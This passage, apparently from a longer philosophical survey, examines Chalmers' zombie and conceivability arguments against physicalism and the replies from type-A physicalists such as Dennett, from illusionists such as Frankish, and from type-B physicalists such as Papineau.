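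For readers unsure whether the idea of a zombie is coherent, Chalmers borrows an example from Block. The people of a large nation such as China organise themselves so that each person does the job of one neuron, with radio links in place of the connections between neurons, and together they control a robot body. Chalmers suspects that this system would be conscious, but he thinks that the many people who doubt it are not contradicting themselves. If he is right, it does not follow from a brain's organisation that it has experience. Replacing the people with neurons would leave the organisation the same, so it is hard to see why it would become a contradiction to say that the system has no experience, and a system of neurons without experience is a zombie.

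The example should help anyone who finds it obvious that a living brain must be conscious, because it separates the brain's organisation from the biology we usually find with it. It won't persuade someone who thinks that being conscious is simply having that organisation.

Another worry is that nobody can imagine a brain in full detail, with its billions of neurons. Chalmers replies that we don't need to. He thinks the details of the neurons could matter to a zombie's conceivability only through what they enable the brain to do, and we can imagine a zombie doing those things as skilfully as we like. Anyone who thinks the details matter in some other way has to explain how.

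Inverts provide a second argument for the same conclusion about physicalism. Some philosophers object that human colours are not symmetrical enough to swap. People can probably distinguish more shades of red than of yellow, and red seems warm while blue seems cool, so an invert might describe a cool-looking colour as warm. Chalmers finds this odd but not contradictory. He adds, following the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, that there could be creatures that see exactly two colours, and that two of these creatures could be physically identical but have their colour experiences swapped.

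### Kinds of conceivability

How much the argument proves depends on what "conceivable" means. The philosopher Christopher Hill once argued that the concepts of pain and of C-fibre firing have no important a priori connection, because a person can fully master either without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that, by that standard, it would also be conceivable that a circle's circumference divided by its diameter is a ratio of whole numbers, which is impossible. A low standard makes it easy to show that zombies are conceivable, but their conceivability is then no evidence that they are possible, so Chalmers sets a high standard.

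Chalmers distinguishes claims that are conceivable at first glance, which the person considering them cannot rule out by reasoning, from claims that are ideally conceivable, which even perfect reasoning could not rule out. A flying pig is conceivable in both senses, while 2 + 2 = 5 is conceivable in neither. When Chalmers wrote, nobody had proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Both the conjecture and its denial were therefore conceivable at first glance, although one of them had to be impossible. Chalmers sees no reason to think that both are ideally conceivable, so he does not treat the example as evidence against the link between conceivability and possibility.

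Andrew Bailey objected that human beings are not perfect reasoners and so cannot know what perfect reasoning would leave open. Chalmers replies that we do know this in some cases. For example, we can tell that perfect reasoning would rule out 0 = 1 and would not rule out that someone exists. These easy cases do not show that we know what perfect reasoning would conclude about zombies. To show that, Chalmers relies on his claim that physics describes only structure and dynamics, from which no truth about experience follows. A reader who is not persuaded by that claim has little reason to accept that zombies are ideally conceivable.

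Chalmers also distinguishes negative from positive conceivability. A claim is negatively conceivable if reasoning does not rule it out. It is positively conceivable if someone can imagine a situation in which it is true and could keep filling in details without running into a contradiction. Someone who imagines mathematicians announcing a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem is imagining that they have made a mistake, not that the theorem is false, because the theorem is true.

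Vivid imagining can also mislead, as a puzzle by José Benardete shows. In it, one grim reaper will kill you at one o'clock if you are still alive, another at half past twelve, another at quarter past, and so on without end, halving the interval since noon each time. Each reaper is easy to imagine. But you cannot survive past noon, because some reaper would already have killed you, and no reaper can kill you, because an earlier one would already have done so. The scenario is positively conceivable at first glance but not on ideal reflection.

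Some philosophers say that nobody can positively conceive of a zombie, because imagining its brain is not enough and it has no experience to imagine. Chalmers answers that we can easily imagine an absence, such as a world without angels. This seems right, but a zombie and a conscious person look alike in the imagination, so we have to stipulate which one we are imagining. If that is a problem, Chalmers can rely on negative conceivability instead, which does not require picturing anything. He then needs the stronger claim that anything we cannot rule out by reasoning alone is possible.

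### Water and XYZ

Kripke's point about heat also applies to water. Chemists needed experiments to find out that water is H2O, so it is ideally conceivable that water is not H2O, even though this is impossible if Kripke is right. Many physicalists think that zombies are likewise conceivable but impossible.

Chalmers answers with two-dimensional semantics, a theory that gives two ways to ask whether a sentence is true in a possible world. In one possible world, the clear liquid in the seas and rivers is XYZ, a substance that looks and tastes like water but isn't H2O. The philosopher Hilary Putnam invented XYZ for a planet he called Twin Earth.

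We can consider this world as actual, which means supposing that our own world has turned out to be like it. If chemists announced tomorrow that they had been wrong and that our seas hold XYZ, we would conclude that water is XYZ. We can also consider the world as counterfactual, which means accepting that our seas hold H2O and asking what would have been the case if they had held XYZ instead. Kripke and Putnam say that the seas would then have held something that resembles water but is not water, because we use the word "water" for the substance that is actually around us.

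| Sentence | Our world | XYZ world considered as actual | XYZ world considered as counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water is not H2O. | false | true | false |
| The seas hold water. | true | true | false |
| The seas hold H2O. | true | false | false |
| The seas hold a clear liquid. | true | true | true |

Of the four sentences, only the two containing "water" have different truth values in the last two columns, because the meanings of "H2O" and "clear liquid" do not depend in this way on what our own seas turn out to contain.

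Chalmers defines a sentence's primary intension as the pattern of its truth values across worlds considered as actual. Its secondary intension is the pattern across worlds considered as counterfactual. A sentence is 1-possible if it is true in at least one world considered as actual, and 2-possible if it is true in at least one world considered as counterfactual. For example, "Water is not H2O" is 1-possible but not 2-possible. Philosophers who call something metaphysically possible without further comment usually mean that it is 2-possible.

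When people conceive that water is not H2O, they are thinking of a possible world, the one with XYZ in its seas. Their only mistake is to say that water would not have been H2O if things had been that way. Chalmers finds the same pattern in Kripke's other examples. Someone who conceives that the morning star is not the evening star is thinking of a possible world in which one body appears in the morning sky and a different one in the evening sky. Chalmers concludes that whatever is ideally conceivable is 1-possible, and he knows of no clear counterexample.

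Laura Schroeter's *The 2D Argument Against Materialism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates two claims within this principle. The first is that if reasoning cannot rule something out, there is a coherent scenario in which it is true, which is little more than a restatement. The second is that every coherent scenario corresponds to a world that really is possible. A physicalist who finds zombies conceivable can deny the second claim, and many do, but the example of water does not support this denial, because in that case a possible world does correspond to the scenario.

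### The two-dimensional argument

If the principle is right, "P and not Q" is 1-possible. This is not yet enough to refute physicalism, which says that P could not have been true without Q and so denies only that "P and not Q" is 2-possible. A physicalist might accept that there is a world of the kind we have in mind when we think of zombies, but argue that we misdescribe it, as we misdescribe the XYZ world if we say that its seas hold water. Chalmers reformulates the argument to deal with this:

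1. "P and not Q" is conceivable.
2. If "P and not Q" is conceivable, it is 1-possible.
3. If "P and not Q" is 1-possible, then either it is 2-possible or experience depends on the hidden intrinsic nature of matter.
4. If "P and not Q" is 2-possible, physicalism is false.
5. Therefore, either physicalism is false or experience depends on the hidden intrinsic nature of matter.

A physicalist who says that we misdescribe the zombie world has to say which words we are misusing. If they are the words about experience, then the inhabitants of the zombie world lack only something that seems like consciousness, not consciousness itself, just as the XYZ world lacks only H2O. But XYZ can look and taste like water without being water, whereas anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke had made this point by comparing pain with heat, since something other than moving molecules could produce the sensation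 of heat without being heat. So if nobody in the zombie world feels anything when we consider it as actual, nobody in it feels anything when we consider it as counterfactual either. In the table, "Someone is conscious" therefore follows the same pattern as "The seas hold H2O", not "The seas hold water".

Chalmers does not think that his case depends on the word "conscious" working differently from "water". If the two words worked the same way, the zombie world would still lack something that our world has, whatever we call it. Similarly, if a world physically identical to ours could have no clear liquid in its seas, that would be a problem for physicalism, even though "water" means H2O.

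Others suggest that words for experiences may work like "now" and "I", which only mark a point of view. Someone could know every physical fact about the history of the universe and still not know that it is eight o'clock now, but nobody thinks "now" refers to a non-physical ingredient of the world. Chalmers replies that this kind of ignorance disappears when we look from outside. A historian who knows all the physical facts about a past night knows what time it was when someone woke up. But if she knows all the physical facts about Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, she may still not know what it will be like for Mary to see red.

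A better reply for the physicalist is that we are misusing the physical words. Physicists identify mass by what it does, such as making a body harder to accelerate and attracting other bodies. In another possible world, a different property, which Chalmers calls "schmass", might do all of this. If our own world turned out to be like that, we would say that mass is schmass. But if we assume that bodies here have mass, we may say that bodies in the other world have no mass, only something that behaves like it. P would then be true in that world considered as actual but false in it considered as counterfactual. Like the XYZ world, the supposed zombie world would contain different stuff from ours, so the zombies would not be our physical duplicates.

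This saves physicalism only if the difference between mass and schmass, or between other properties like them, explains why we are conscious and the supposed zombies are not. The two worlds have the same structure and dynamics, so the explanation has to lie in what mass and charge are in themselves, apart from anything they do. This view is called Russellian monism, after Bertrand Russell, who held that physics describes how matter behaves but not what it is in itself. The argument cannot exclude this view, so Chalmers concludes that either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

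In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers concluded simply that materialism is false. He considered the Russellian monist reply but thought it probably rested on a mistake about words, since we would call anything that behaved exactly like an electron an electron, whatever its hidden nature. In the later paper he finds it more plausible that a word such as "mass" refers to the property that actually plays the role of mass, so he weakens the conclusion. The change makes less difference than it may seem, because he had already said in 1996 that the reply leads to a view close to his own dualism. His reason was that God could make a world that no physicist could tell from ours and still have to give its matter the right hidden nature. Russellian monism counts as physicalism if that hidden nature counts as physical, but Chalmers expects many physicalists to reject it because it relies on speculation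 about properties that physics does not describe.

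## The view that nothing is left to explain

Type-A physicalists reject Chalmers' starting premise that zombies are conceivable. They hold that once scientists have explained the functions, nothing about consciousness is left to explain. On this view, anything that performs all our functions is conscious, so the idea of a zombie is contradictory, even if the contradiction is not obvious.

Some type-A physicalists say that consciousness does not exist. Others say that it exists, but that the word just means some function, such as the ability to report one's own states. Chalmers treats this as a difference in wording, because both groups agree that people have these abilities and deny that people are conscious in any further sense.

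The view is stronger than the claim that experience is a brain process. Clark, who commented on the 1995 paper, believes that experience is the same thing as a certain function, but that we have to discover this by observation, as chemists discovered that water is H2O. He accepts that a question about experience needs answering, whereas a type-A physicalist thinks that explaining the functions already answers it.

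### What Dennett finds in his own experience

According to Chalmers, only Dennett among the physicalists who commented on his paper said outright that the functions are all that need explaining. In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness* (1996), Dennett lists what impresses him about his own consciousness: his delight in some things and dismay at others, his sinking feelings of foreboding, his inability to keep more than a few items in mind at once, and his capacity to be moved to tears by a vivid memory of the death of someone he loved. He considers all of these to be functions, or dispositions to perform them, and says that without them he could not tell which of his states he was thinking about. "Subtract them away, and nothing is left", he writes, except some people's "weird conviction" that there is a residue that cannot move us, annoy us or remind us of anything.

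This view is most persuasive for states like pain. Suppose your toothache no longer distracts or bothers you, you don't want it to stop, and you won't remember it tomorrow. It is hard to say what would be left of the pain. In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, Dennett (1995) sketches how pain might have become so awful. In a simple animal, a sensor that detects damage can trigger withdrawal directly. In humans, other aims can override the signal, and the conflict between them produces complaints, memories, resolutions and wishes for revenge. He thinks the feeling of pain consists of effects like these, spread across many systems in the brain.

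Dennett also warns neuroscientists against leaving the felt qualities until last. He imagines a neuroscientist called Crock who admits that he has said almost nothing about perception and has set it aside. Dennett says brain scientists used to make this mistake when they treated vision as a kind of television, in which the eyes send a picture to a screen in the brain and the work of understanding it begins only afterward. In fact the analysis begins in the retina, and a scientist who has explained every stage of it has no separate step of perceiving left to explain. Chalmers replies that "perception" can mean either the processing or the experience of seeing, and that explaining every stage accounts only for the processing.

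Chalmers finds Dennett's list incomplete. When he introspects, he is struck most by the emotion itself and the visual field before him, rather than his ability to be moved to tears. He also doubts that foreboding and delight are only functions. He answers the subtraction argument with a comparison by the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. If we take away a colour's hue, arguably nothing noticeable remains, but a colour also has brightness and saturation. Similarly, experience might require functions and still be more than functions.

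Rosenberg's comparison shows that Dennett's conclusion does not follow from the subtraction, but it does not show that experience involves anything more than functions. Chalmers bases that claim on what he finds in his own case, and Dennett says he finds something else.

### Whether people really imagine zombies

Dennett thinks that the many people who are sure they can conceive of a zombie are imagining something simpler and calling it a zombie. For example, the philosophers Owen Flanagan and Thomas Polger wrote that zombies would be very unlikely to develop words for mental states. But zombies behave exactly as we do, so they are as likely as we are to develop such words. Dennett found a similar mistake among his students, who thought that a zombie would pull its hand off a hot stove but would not be upset by the memory of pain.

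To make the mistake easier to see, Dennett invented the "zimbo", a zombie that has states about its own states. If you ask a zimbo how your last question struck it, it will tell you. It believes it is conscious, and it wonders why pain has to hurt. Any zombie that behaves like a human must be a zimbo. Dennett suspects that people who contrast themselves with zombies are really thinking of something like a moth, which responds to signals but does not reflect on its responses. He challenges them to find a difference between people and zombies that is not just the difference between zimboes and simpler zombies.

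Daniel Dennett compares consciousness with health. Someone might say that a body without health could in principle do anything a healthy body does, including swim the English Channel, and then wonder what health is for. The puzzle arises only if that person thinks of health as an extra part that could be removed while everything else went on working properly.

Dennett has shown that some philosophers describe zombies inconsistently, but Chalmers does not make this mistake. His zombie twin complains about its shoulder and talks about consciousness just as he does. He can answer the challenge by saying that people have experience, while zimboes and simpler zombies do not. Dennett would say this only repeats the claim. To refute Chalmers, a type-A physicalist has to find a contradiction in a correctly imagined zombie.

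### Two attempts to find the contradiction

In *Sniffing the Camembert*, the economist Cottrell (1999) begins by asking who has to prove what. Anyone who doubts that unicorns are conceivable can look at a drawing of one. We could even make a film about a man who behaves normally until a surgeon opens his skull and finds only sawdust. But a film about a zombie would look just like a film about anyone else. Cottrell concludes that people who say they can conceive of zombies should say more about what they are conceiving.

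He then tries to fill in the details himself, with a case that should be easier to imagine than a complete zombie:

1. If zombies are conceivable, so is a woman who has lost only her visual experience, while her eyes and brain still give her all the usual information.
2. Her behaviour is normal except that she sometimes mentions the loss.
3. Looking out of a window, she describes yellow and russet leaves, long shadows on the grass, and bricks that remind her of a childhood paintbox. She then adds that she cannot see any of this as she used to.
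4. We can make sense of her last remark only as a delusion.
5. So her condition is not conceivable, and neither is a zombie.

Cottrell thinks that zombies seem conceivable because we picture devices such as thermostats, which plainly process information without feeling anything. Blindsight can also make them seem conceivable. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can partly discriminate what is there. Cottrell admits that this once persuaded him. He now thinks that because these patients get so little visual information, they are a poor guide to whether someone who can describe every leaf could lack conscious experience.

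The argument is weakest between steps 4 and 5. We might never believe the woman, but that does not show her remark is contradictory. Cottrell acknowledges that Chalmers also finds such cases wildly implausible, because Chalmers thinks the laws of nature tie experience to the way a brain is organised. The remark is strange partly because it clashes with the rest of her description, whereas a zombie would never say such a thing.

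Cottrell has a better objection to the way Chalmers uses Block's example of a nation that does the work of a brain. Chalmers asks readers to imagine that the nation lacks experience and then to imagine the same of a brain. Cottrell compares this to helping someone imagine that all American money is counterfeit by first asking him to imagine the same of a small, poor country's money. The first step is easier, perhaps only because of prejudice. If so, we can learn little about brains from our readiness to doubt that the nation is conscious.

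Robert Kirk, who gave philosophers' zombies their name, looks for the contradiction elsewhere. Kirk, in *Zapping the Zombies*, starts from a picture of human beings that he takes from epiphenomenalism:

1. Every physical effect has a physical cause.
2. People are conscious because they have certain non-physical properties.
3. Physical processes cause these properties, but the properties have no physical effects.
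4. A person consists of a working body and these properties, and nothing else.

Kirk argues that anyone who finds zombies conceivable must also find this picture conceivable. He then argues that the picture is incoherent and concludes that zombies are not conceivable.

Kirk objects that people think about their experiences, attend to them and compare them. A man might compare the tastes of two wines and buy another bottle of the one he prefers. To do this he has to store and retrieve information, which involves causes and effects. The non-physical properties cannot store or retrieve information, because they affect neither the body nor one another. The man's body must do it all, and Kirk asks what could make the processes in that body be about those properties.

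Kirk imagines that he has a zombie twin called Zob. The laws of nature in Zob's world change, and the processes in Zob's visual system begin to produce moving coloured pictures on the soles of his feet. The pictures match those processes in every detail, but Zob never notices them, and his thoughts are plainly not about them. If the pictures were replaced with non-physical properties that Zob's brain also caused and that also matched what happened in it, these would affect his thoughts no more than the pictures did. Kirk therefore sees no reason why Zob's thoughts should be about them. If Kirk is right, epiphenomenalism implies that people cannot even think about the properties that are supposed to make them conscious.

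This argument is stronger than Cottrell's because Kirk identifies where the contradiction lies. But he only assumes that anyone who finds zombies conceivable must also find the view he attacks conceivable. He says he could prove this but leaves out the proof. Defenders of zombies can also reject the comparison with the pictures by saying that having an experience already means being aware of it, whereas Zob would have to look at his feet to become aware of the pictures. They would still have to explain how this awareness gets into his thoughts if it has no effects.

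### Life, heat and light

Type-A physicalists often argue from the history of science. They point to cases where someone might have said that explaining the functions left something out, and would have been wrong.

Life is the best-known case. Dennett imagines a vitalist, someone who thinks living things need a special vital ingredient. The vitalist grants that biologists may explain reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair, but says they will still not have explained life itself. He claims he can imagine something that does all these things and is not alive. Dennett answers that the vitalist cannot imagine this, because there is nothing more to being alive than doing these things.

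Chalmers replies that real vitalists doubted that matter could perform the functions of life, and did not ask why life accompanied those functions. He cites Broad, who thought that no mechanical account could explain what living things do, but also that "being alive" just means behaving in certain ways. Chalmers seems right about the history, though Broad is the only vitalist he discusses. Dennett himself says that nobody would have taken vitalism seriously if vitalists had not been trying to explain phenomena such as reproduction and metabolism.

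The reply shows that the history of biology gives us no reason to expect experience to turn out to be a set of functions. But Dennett also uses his vitalist to make a point that does not depend on history. Chalmers agrees that the vitalist is mistaken to think he has found a further question, so Dennett asks how Chalmers knows that his own further question is not the same kind of mistake. Chalmers answers that we can see nothing about life that needs explaining beyond its functions, but in the case of consciousness we can also see experience.

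In Patricia Churchland's example, as Chalmers presents it, someone might once have complained that the theory of moving molecules left out heat itself. Chalmers replies that the theory explains how heat expands metals, starts fires and passes from one body to another. It leaves out only the sensation of hotness, which physicists reasonably set aside until someone has a theory of consciousness. This reply succeeds because the only part of the example that looks like a hard problem is an experience. A type-A physicalist may say that the sensation is also a set of functions, but the theory of heat does not show this.

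Paul Churchland draws an analogy with light. He imagines a nineteenth-century critic who says that the electromagnetic theory leaves out "luminescence". The critic has his own versions of Mary, who is blind but knows all the physics of light, and of the zombie world, which is physically like ours but completely dark. Chalmers answers that blind Mary lacks the experience of seeing, and that the dark world makes sense only as one in which light travels as usual but nobody sees it. Again, the example seems convincing only because it relies on experience, in this case the experience of seeing.

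Churchland could say that by luminescence he means something other than the experience of seeing. Chalmers replies that we would then have no reason to believe in luminescence. He argues that we learn about things outside us only through their structure and function, and that consciousness is the one case where we have access to more than that. This makes it hard to refute him by analogy with any external object. But someone who thinks we also know our own minds only through processes that can go wrong will not accept the contrast.

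### Experience as an illusion

Keith Frankish begins *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016) with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move things by thought. If someone seems to have this power, we can revise physics to allow for it, look for a known force that explains it, or suspect a trick and try to find out how it works. Frankish thinks that dualists revise our picture of nature to make room for consciousness, and that most physicalists try to explain it with the science we have. He proposes to treat it as a trick, and calls this view illusionism.

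Frankish and Chalmers use the word "experience" differently. Frankish means the states that our sensory systems produce, and he agrees that these exist. He denies that they have phenomenal properties, the felt qualities that are supposed to make it like something to be in them. So he thinks there is no experience in Chalmers' sense, although the brain represents itself as having it. On his account, when you look at a ripe apple, your brain registers that it is in a complicated state with many effects on your memory, mood and attention. It leaves out most of the detail and represents the state as having one simple quality, the redness of red.

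The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey compares this with an object designed by Richard Gregory, which looks like an impossible solid triangle from one angle but is an ungainly open structure from most others. We should ask why an ordinary object looks that way, since it would be pointless to ask how wood or metal can take an impossible shape. Frankish likewise replaces the hard problem with the "illusion problem" of explaining why we seem to have phenomenal properties. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (2024), he suggests that the brain evolved simplified models of its own reactions because they help us seek out some experiences and avoid others.

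His main argument is that if something resists physical explanation, or shows up from only one point of view, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion. The explanatory gap and the apparent conceivability of zombies would then support illusionism at least as well as dualism. He also argues that we can explain why people believe in phenomenal properties without supposing that these properties exist.

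Many physicalists accept part of this. They say that felt qualities are real and physical, but that introspection makes them seem private or impossible to describe when they are not. Frankish asks what remains of a felt quality without such features. If all that remains is a physical state that leads us to believe in a felt quality, he thinks these physicalists are already illusionists.

### What illusionists deny

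The philosopher Galen Strawson objects that if illusionism is true, nobody has ever suffered. Frankish replies that pain is real and is a complex reaction to harm, involving changes in the body, thought and behaviour. He denies only that pain also has a quality, distinct from these reactions, that only the person in pain could detect. Similarly, Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction without denying that people had seizures, and biologists gave up the vital force without denying that people were alive.

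Strawson thinks this merely gives the name "consciousness" to something else. Frankish agrees that people scream, plead and dread the next attack. But Strawson uses "suffering" to mean something beyond these reactions, and he and Frankish disagree about whether it exists.

If a zombie lacks only phenomenal properties, illusionists must say that we are zombies. Frankish accepts this, but he rejects Chalmers' description of a zombie as "dark inside". A zombie monitors its own states just as we do, so on his view it has the same kind of inner life.

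Frankish (2025) applies the view to research on animals in *Closing the Cartesian Bureau de Change*, his review of a book by the philosopher Walter Veit. If a state is conscious because of what it does, there is no hard problem, only an "easy" problem that he calls "fiendishly difficult". Biologists can then explain how consciousness evolved, since natural selection depends only on effects. Veit traces consciousness to a system that helped early animals choose between actions by rating them all on one scale from bad to good. Frankish likes this proposal but objects when Veit writes as if animals act on the ratings because of how the ratings feel. He says that a state needs only the right effects to guide an animal, and that admitting even one irreducible feeling would bring back the whole hard problem.

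Veit, in *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, replies that feeling bad simply is being in a state that regulates behaviour in this way. He wants to keep the word "qualia" and let science change its meaning, as physicists changed the meaning of "energy". He adds that scientific theories and experiments, rather than metaphysical arguments, defeated vitalism, and he expects the same to happen here. However, he leaves open whether feelings are functions or the brain states that perform them. If he thinks we must find out by observation which they are, his position is closer to Clark's than to Dennett's.

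A common objection is that an illusion is itself an experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the example that if you are under the impression that you are in pain, you are already experiencing something. Frankish agrees that this would be true if the impression were a feeling like pain. But he uses "illusion" to mean that the brain represents itself as being in a state with a certain quality, and reacts as if it were. Just as a description of a red apple need not be red, he thinks a representation of a felt quality need not feel like anything.

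This answer resolves the contradiction in illusionism, but most people still cannot believe the theory. Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, argues that illusionists should be able to explain why their thesis seems uniquely absurd, and that this is difficult. People can accept that a stick in water only looks bent, but find it almost impossible to take seriously the idea that their pain only seems to hurt.

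### Who is assuming the conclusion

Each side accuses the other of assuming what it set out to prove. Chalmers says that after explaining all the functions, we can still ask why experience accompanies them. Dennett says this only restates Chalmers' conclusion. He also asks for independent evidence that experience is a basic feature of the world, like the evidence that led physicists to introduce their basic properties. Without it, he says, we might as well count cuteness as a basic property alongside mass and charge, because some things are obviously cute and we can imagine someone who functions exactly like a cute person but isn't cute.

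Chalmers answers that experience is one of the things a theory has to explain, not something he introduces to explain something else. With cuteness, we need to explain only the appearance and behavior of cute people and our responses to them. He thinks that when Dennett asks for independent evidence, he already assumes that only functions need explaining. Dennett makes the same assumption when he counts foreboding and delight as functions.

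But Chalmers concedes that there would be "some justice" in the charge against him. His arguments all assume that people are conscious in a sense that he explicitly distinguishes from functions such as report. Dennett rejects that assumption. The arguments can still be a problem for physicalists who accept it, like Clark, but they give a consistent type-A physicalist no reason to change his mind.

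Chalmers thinks that Dennett has more to prove. He says that in informal surveys, even at Dennett's own university, Tufts, most people thought that something beyond the functions needs explaining, and that Dennett himself calls his view radical and counterintuitive. Type-A physicalists therefore have to persuade people, but the popularity of the opposing view is weak evidence that they are wrong. Dennett suspects that people hold the popular view because they imagine zombies badly, and illusionists expect nearly everyone to hold it because they think human brains produce it. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), his reply to commentators, Frankish accepts that the intuition is powerful but thinks it is rational not to trust it while the neuroscience of consciousness is so undeveloped.

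Frankish's argument from resistance to physical explanation does not depend on the assumption that only functions need explaining, but it does require at least a remote possibility that we are wrong about having phenomenal properties. Chalmers holds that we are directly acquainted with these properties, which would rule out such an error. Frankish replies that we must still represent a property to think or talk about it, and representations can be wrong. This is a good reason to doubt what people say about the details of their experiences, but it is less clear that someone with a toothache could be wrong that it feels like anything at all.

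## The view that experience is physical even though zombies can be conceived

Type-B physicalists agree with Chalmers that people have experiences, that explaining the functions leaves the experiences unexplained, and that zombies are conceivable. But they hold that experience is physical, so zombies are impossible. The view appeals to people who find physicalism plausible but cannot believe that a toothache only seems to feel like something. In 2002 Chalmers judged that type-A physicalists were "a distinct minority" even among physicalists.

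### One thing under two concepts

Two concepts can refer to the same thing even if we need evidence to discover that they do, as with water and H2O. Type-B physicalists say this is true of the concepts of pain and of some brain state, with C-fibre firing again as the stand-in. We think of pain in terms of how it feels, and of nerve fibres in terms of what physiologists tell us about them. If pain is C-fibre firing, a zombie whose C-fibres fire without pain is as impossible as a glass of H2O that contains no water.

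Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, describes how people could discover that pain is C-fibre firing. They might notice that the two always occur together, or that they have the same causes and effects. The fact that water and H2O both expand on freezing is good evidence that water is H2O, and we know that water expands from observation, not from the meaning of the word. Similarly, if bodily damage caused both pain and C-fibre firing, and both made people pull away, that would support the claim that pain is C-fibre firing.

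Papineau also has a general argument that works even if nobody knows which brain state pain is. Pain has physical effects, such as making a hand move. If every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, then something physical is enough to make the hand move. He concludes that pain must be physical, since otherwise it could not have this effect.

He leaves open whether pain is a particular kind of nerve activity or a more general state that an octopus could share, such as being in some state that damage causes and that leads to avoidance. In the second case pain would be a function, as Dennett thinks, but we would have learned this from evidence rather than from our concept of pain.

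Papineau thinks that anyone who fully accepts such an identity has nothing left to explain. Someone who learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens can ask why he had two names, but not why Twain was Clemens, because there was only ever one man. Likewise, asking why C-fibre firing comes with pain makes sense only if they are two things. The question seems pressing, he says, because even physicalists find the identity hard to believe. They still picture pain as something the brain gives off, so they wonder why only some processes give it off. He adds that nobody can derive "today is Tuesday" from physics either, yet nobody finds that mysterious.

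This may well explain the feeling of mystery, but perhaps people find the identity hard to believe because nothing they could learn about C-fibres would lead them to expect pain. Either way, Chalmers' main objection is about what we can deduce, not how we feel.

### An identity that works like a basic law

A perfect reasoner who knew the complete physical truth could deduce that genes are made of DNA. Type-B physicalists cannot claim that she could also deduce that pain is C-fibre firing, because she could then rule out zombies by reasoning, and type-A physicalism would be true. So type-B physicalists have to add the identity between pain and C-fibre firing to their theory as a principle that follows from nothing more basic. Chalmers calls such an identity epistemically primitive.

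Chalmers says that in the rest of science, the only principles that can't be derived from anything else are the basic laws of nature, and a basic law always connects two different properties. If we treated the link between C-fibres and pain in the same way, it would be a psychophysical law and pain would not be physical. Type-B physicalists call the link an identity instead, which Chalmers compares to theft rather than "honest toil". He thinks they do this mainly because they are already committed to physicalism. That is a little unfair to Papineau, whose argument from the effects of pain gives an independent reason to prefer an identity, at least for anyone who accepts causal closure.

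In *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001), Chalmers and Jackson, the philosopher who invented Mary, also reply to the claim that identities need no explanation. They agree that it sounds odd to ask why Twain was Clemens, but repeat Chalmers' earlier point that we could deduce the identity from other facts. Suppose someone accepts that Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and published it under the name "Mark Twain", but insists that Twain never existed. We would tell him that he has already granted that Clemens was Twain. But unless type-A physicalism is true, someone can accept every fact about a man's C-fibres without having granted that the man is in pain. So even if Papineau is right that no identity has an explanation, the identity of pain with C-fibre firing would still differ from the others.

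### Deducing the facts about water

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker (1999) argue in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* that nobody could deduce ordinary facts about water from physics, any more than facts about pain. If they are right, then since nobody doubts that water is physical, our failure to deduce facts about pain is no evidence that pain is not physical.

One of their examples is a person who has never heard of molecules. We give her a complete theory of physics and a description of some boiling H2O in terms of its particles. She cannot conclude that water is boiling, because for all she knows the water around her is made of something else. Chalmers and Jackson accept this but say she lacks only information about her location, like a traveller whose map has no "you are here" marker.

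In another example, a non-physical "ghost heat" exists alongside moving molecules and does everything they do. Physics does not rule out this second kind of heat, so it does not follow from physics that heat is the motion of molecules. Chalmers and Jackson answer by adding "and that is all" to the physical description, as Chalmers does in the zombie argument.

Block and Stalnaker also argue that no definition of "water" would support the deduction. The reply is that we can often work out whether a concept applies to a case without having a definition, as an example by Edmund Gettier shows. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Most readers can see that Smith does not know what he has inferred, although it is true and he has good reason to believe it.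 Yet philosophers have not agreed on a definition of knowledge after decades of trying.

A harder objection is that this reasoning may not be a priori. Block and Stalnaker say that when we decide by reflection what would count as water, we rely on theories and methods absorbed from science, such as a preference for simple hypotheses. Chalmers and Jackson reply that we can also judge what would count as water in a world that is not simple. The belief that our world is simple cannot justify that judgement, because the belief would be false in such a world. They add that a reasoner with a complete description of our world can learn from it that our world is simple.

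Chalmers and Jackson give the reasoner the complete truth about everyone's experiences as well as the physical facts, because people recognise water partly by how it looks and tastes. They imagine a machine that stores all this information, works out how matter is arranged on a large scale, and lets its user have any of the experiences described. Someone with no other evidence could use it to find out whether a lake contains water. Adding the facts about experience supports the contrast between water and experience, though it may look like a concession to Block and Stalnaker. If the facts about water follow once the facts about experience are added, then experience is the only thing missing from the physical facts.

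The reply seems to answer the examples, but it relies on a claim about perfect reasoners that nobody can test, and Papineau still doubts that "water" has the kind of meaning the deduction needs. Schaffer's gap between atoms and molecules raises a further difficulty. Chalmers and Jackson say that if anyone doubts whether we can know a priori that a whole has the combined mass of its parts, we can add that principle to the physics. A type-B physicalist may ask why she cannot add her own principle about pain. But the principle about mass uses only the terms of physics, whereas hers includes pain, which is what we wanted to explain.

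### Strong necessities

Type-B physicalists need to claim only that the complete physical truth could not have held without the truths about experience, not that experiences are identical to physical states. Kripke showed that we can learn some necessary truths only from evidence, and type-B physicalists can say that their claim is one of these, although Kripke disagreed.

Chalmers replies that Kripke's examples are different. When we conceive that water is not H2O, the XYZ world fits what we have in mind. A type-B physicalist has to say that no possible world, even considered as actual, fits what we have in mind when we conceive of zombies. Chalmers calls this kind of necessity a strong necessity. If there were such a necessity, then in Kripke's image of creation, God could describe a zombie world without contradicting himself but could not make one.

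Chalmers sees no good reason to believe in strong necessities. There are no clear examples elsewhere, and he thinks people accept them here mostly to save physicalism. They would also introduce two basic kinds of possibility, since some worlds would be coherent yet impossible, with no further explanation. Kripke's examples need only one set of possible worlds, because we can describe each world in two ways.

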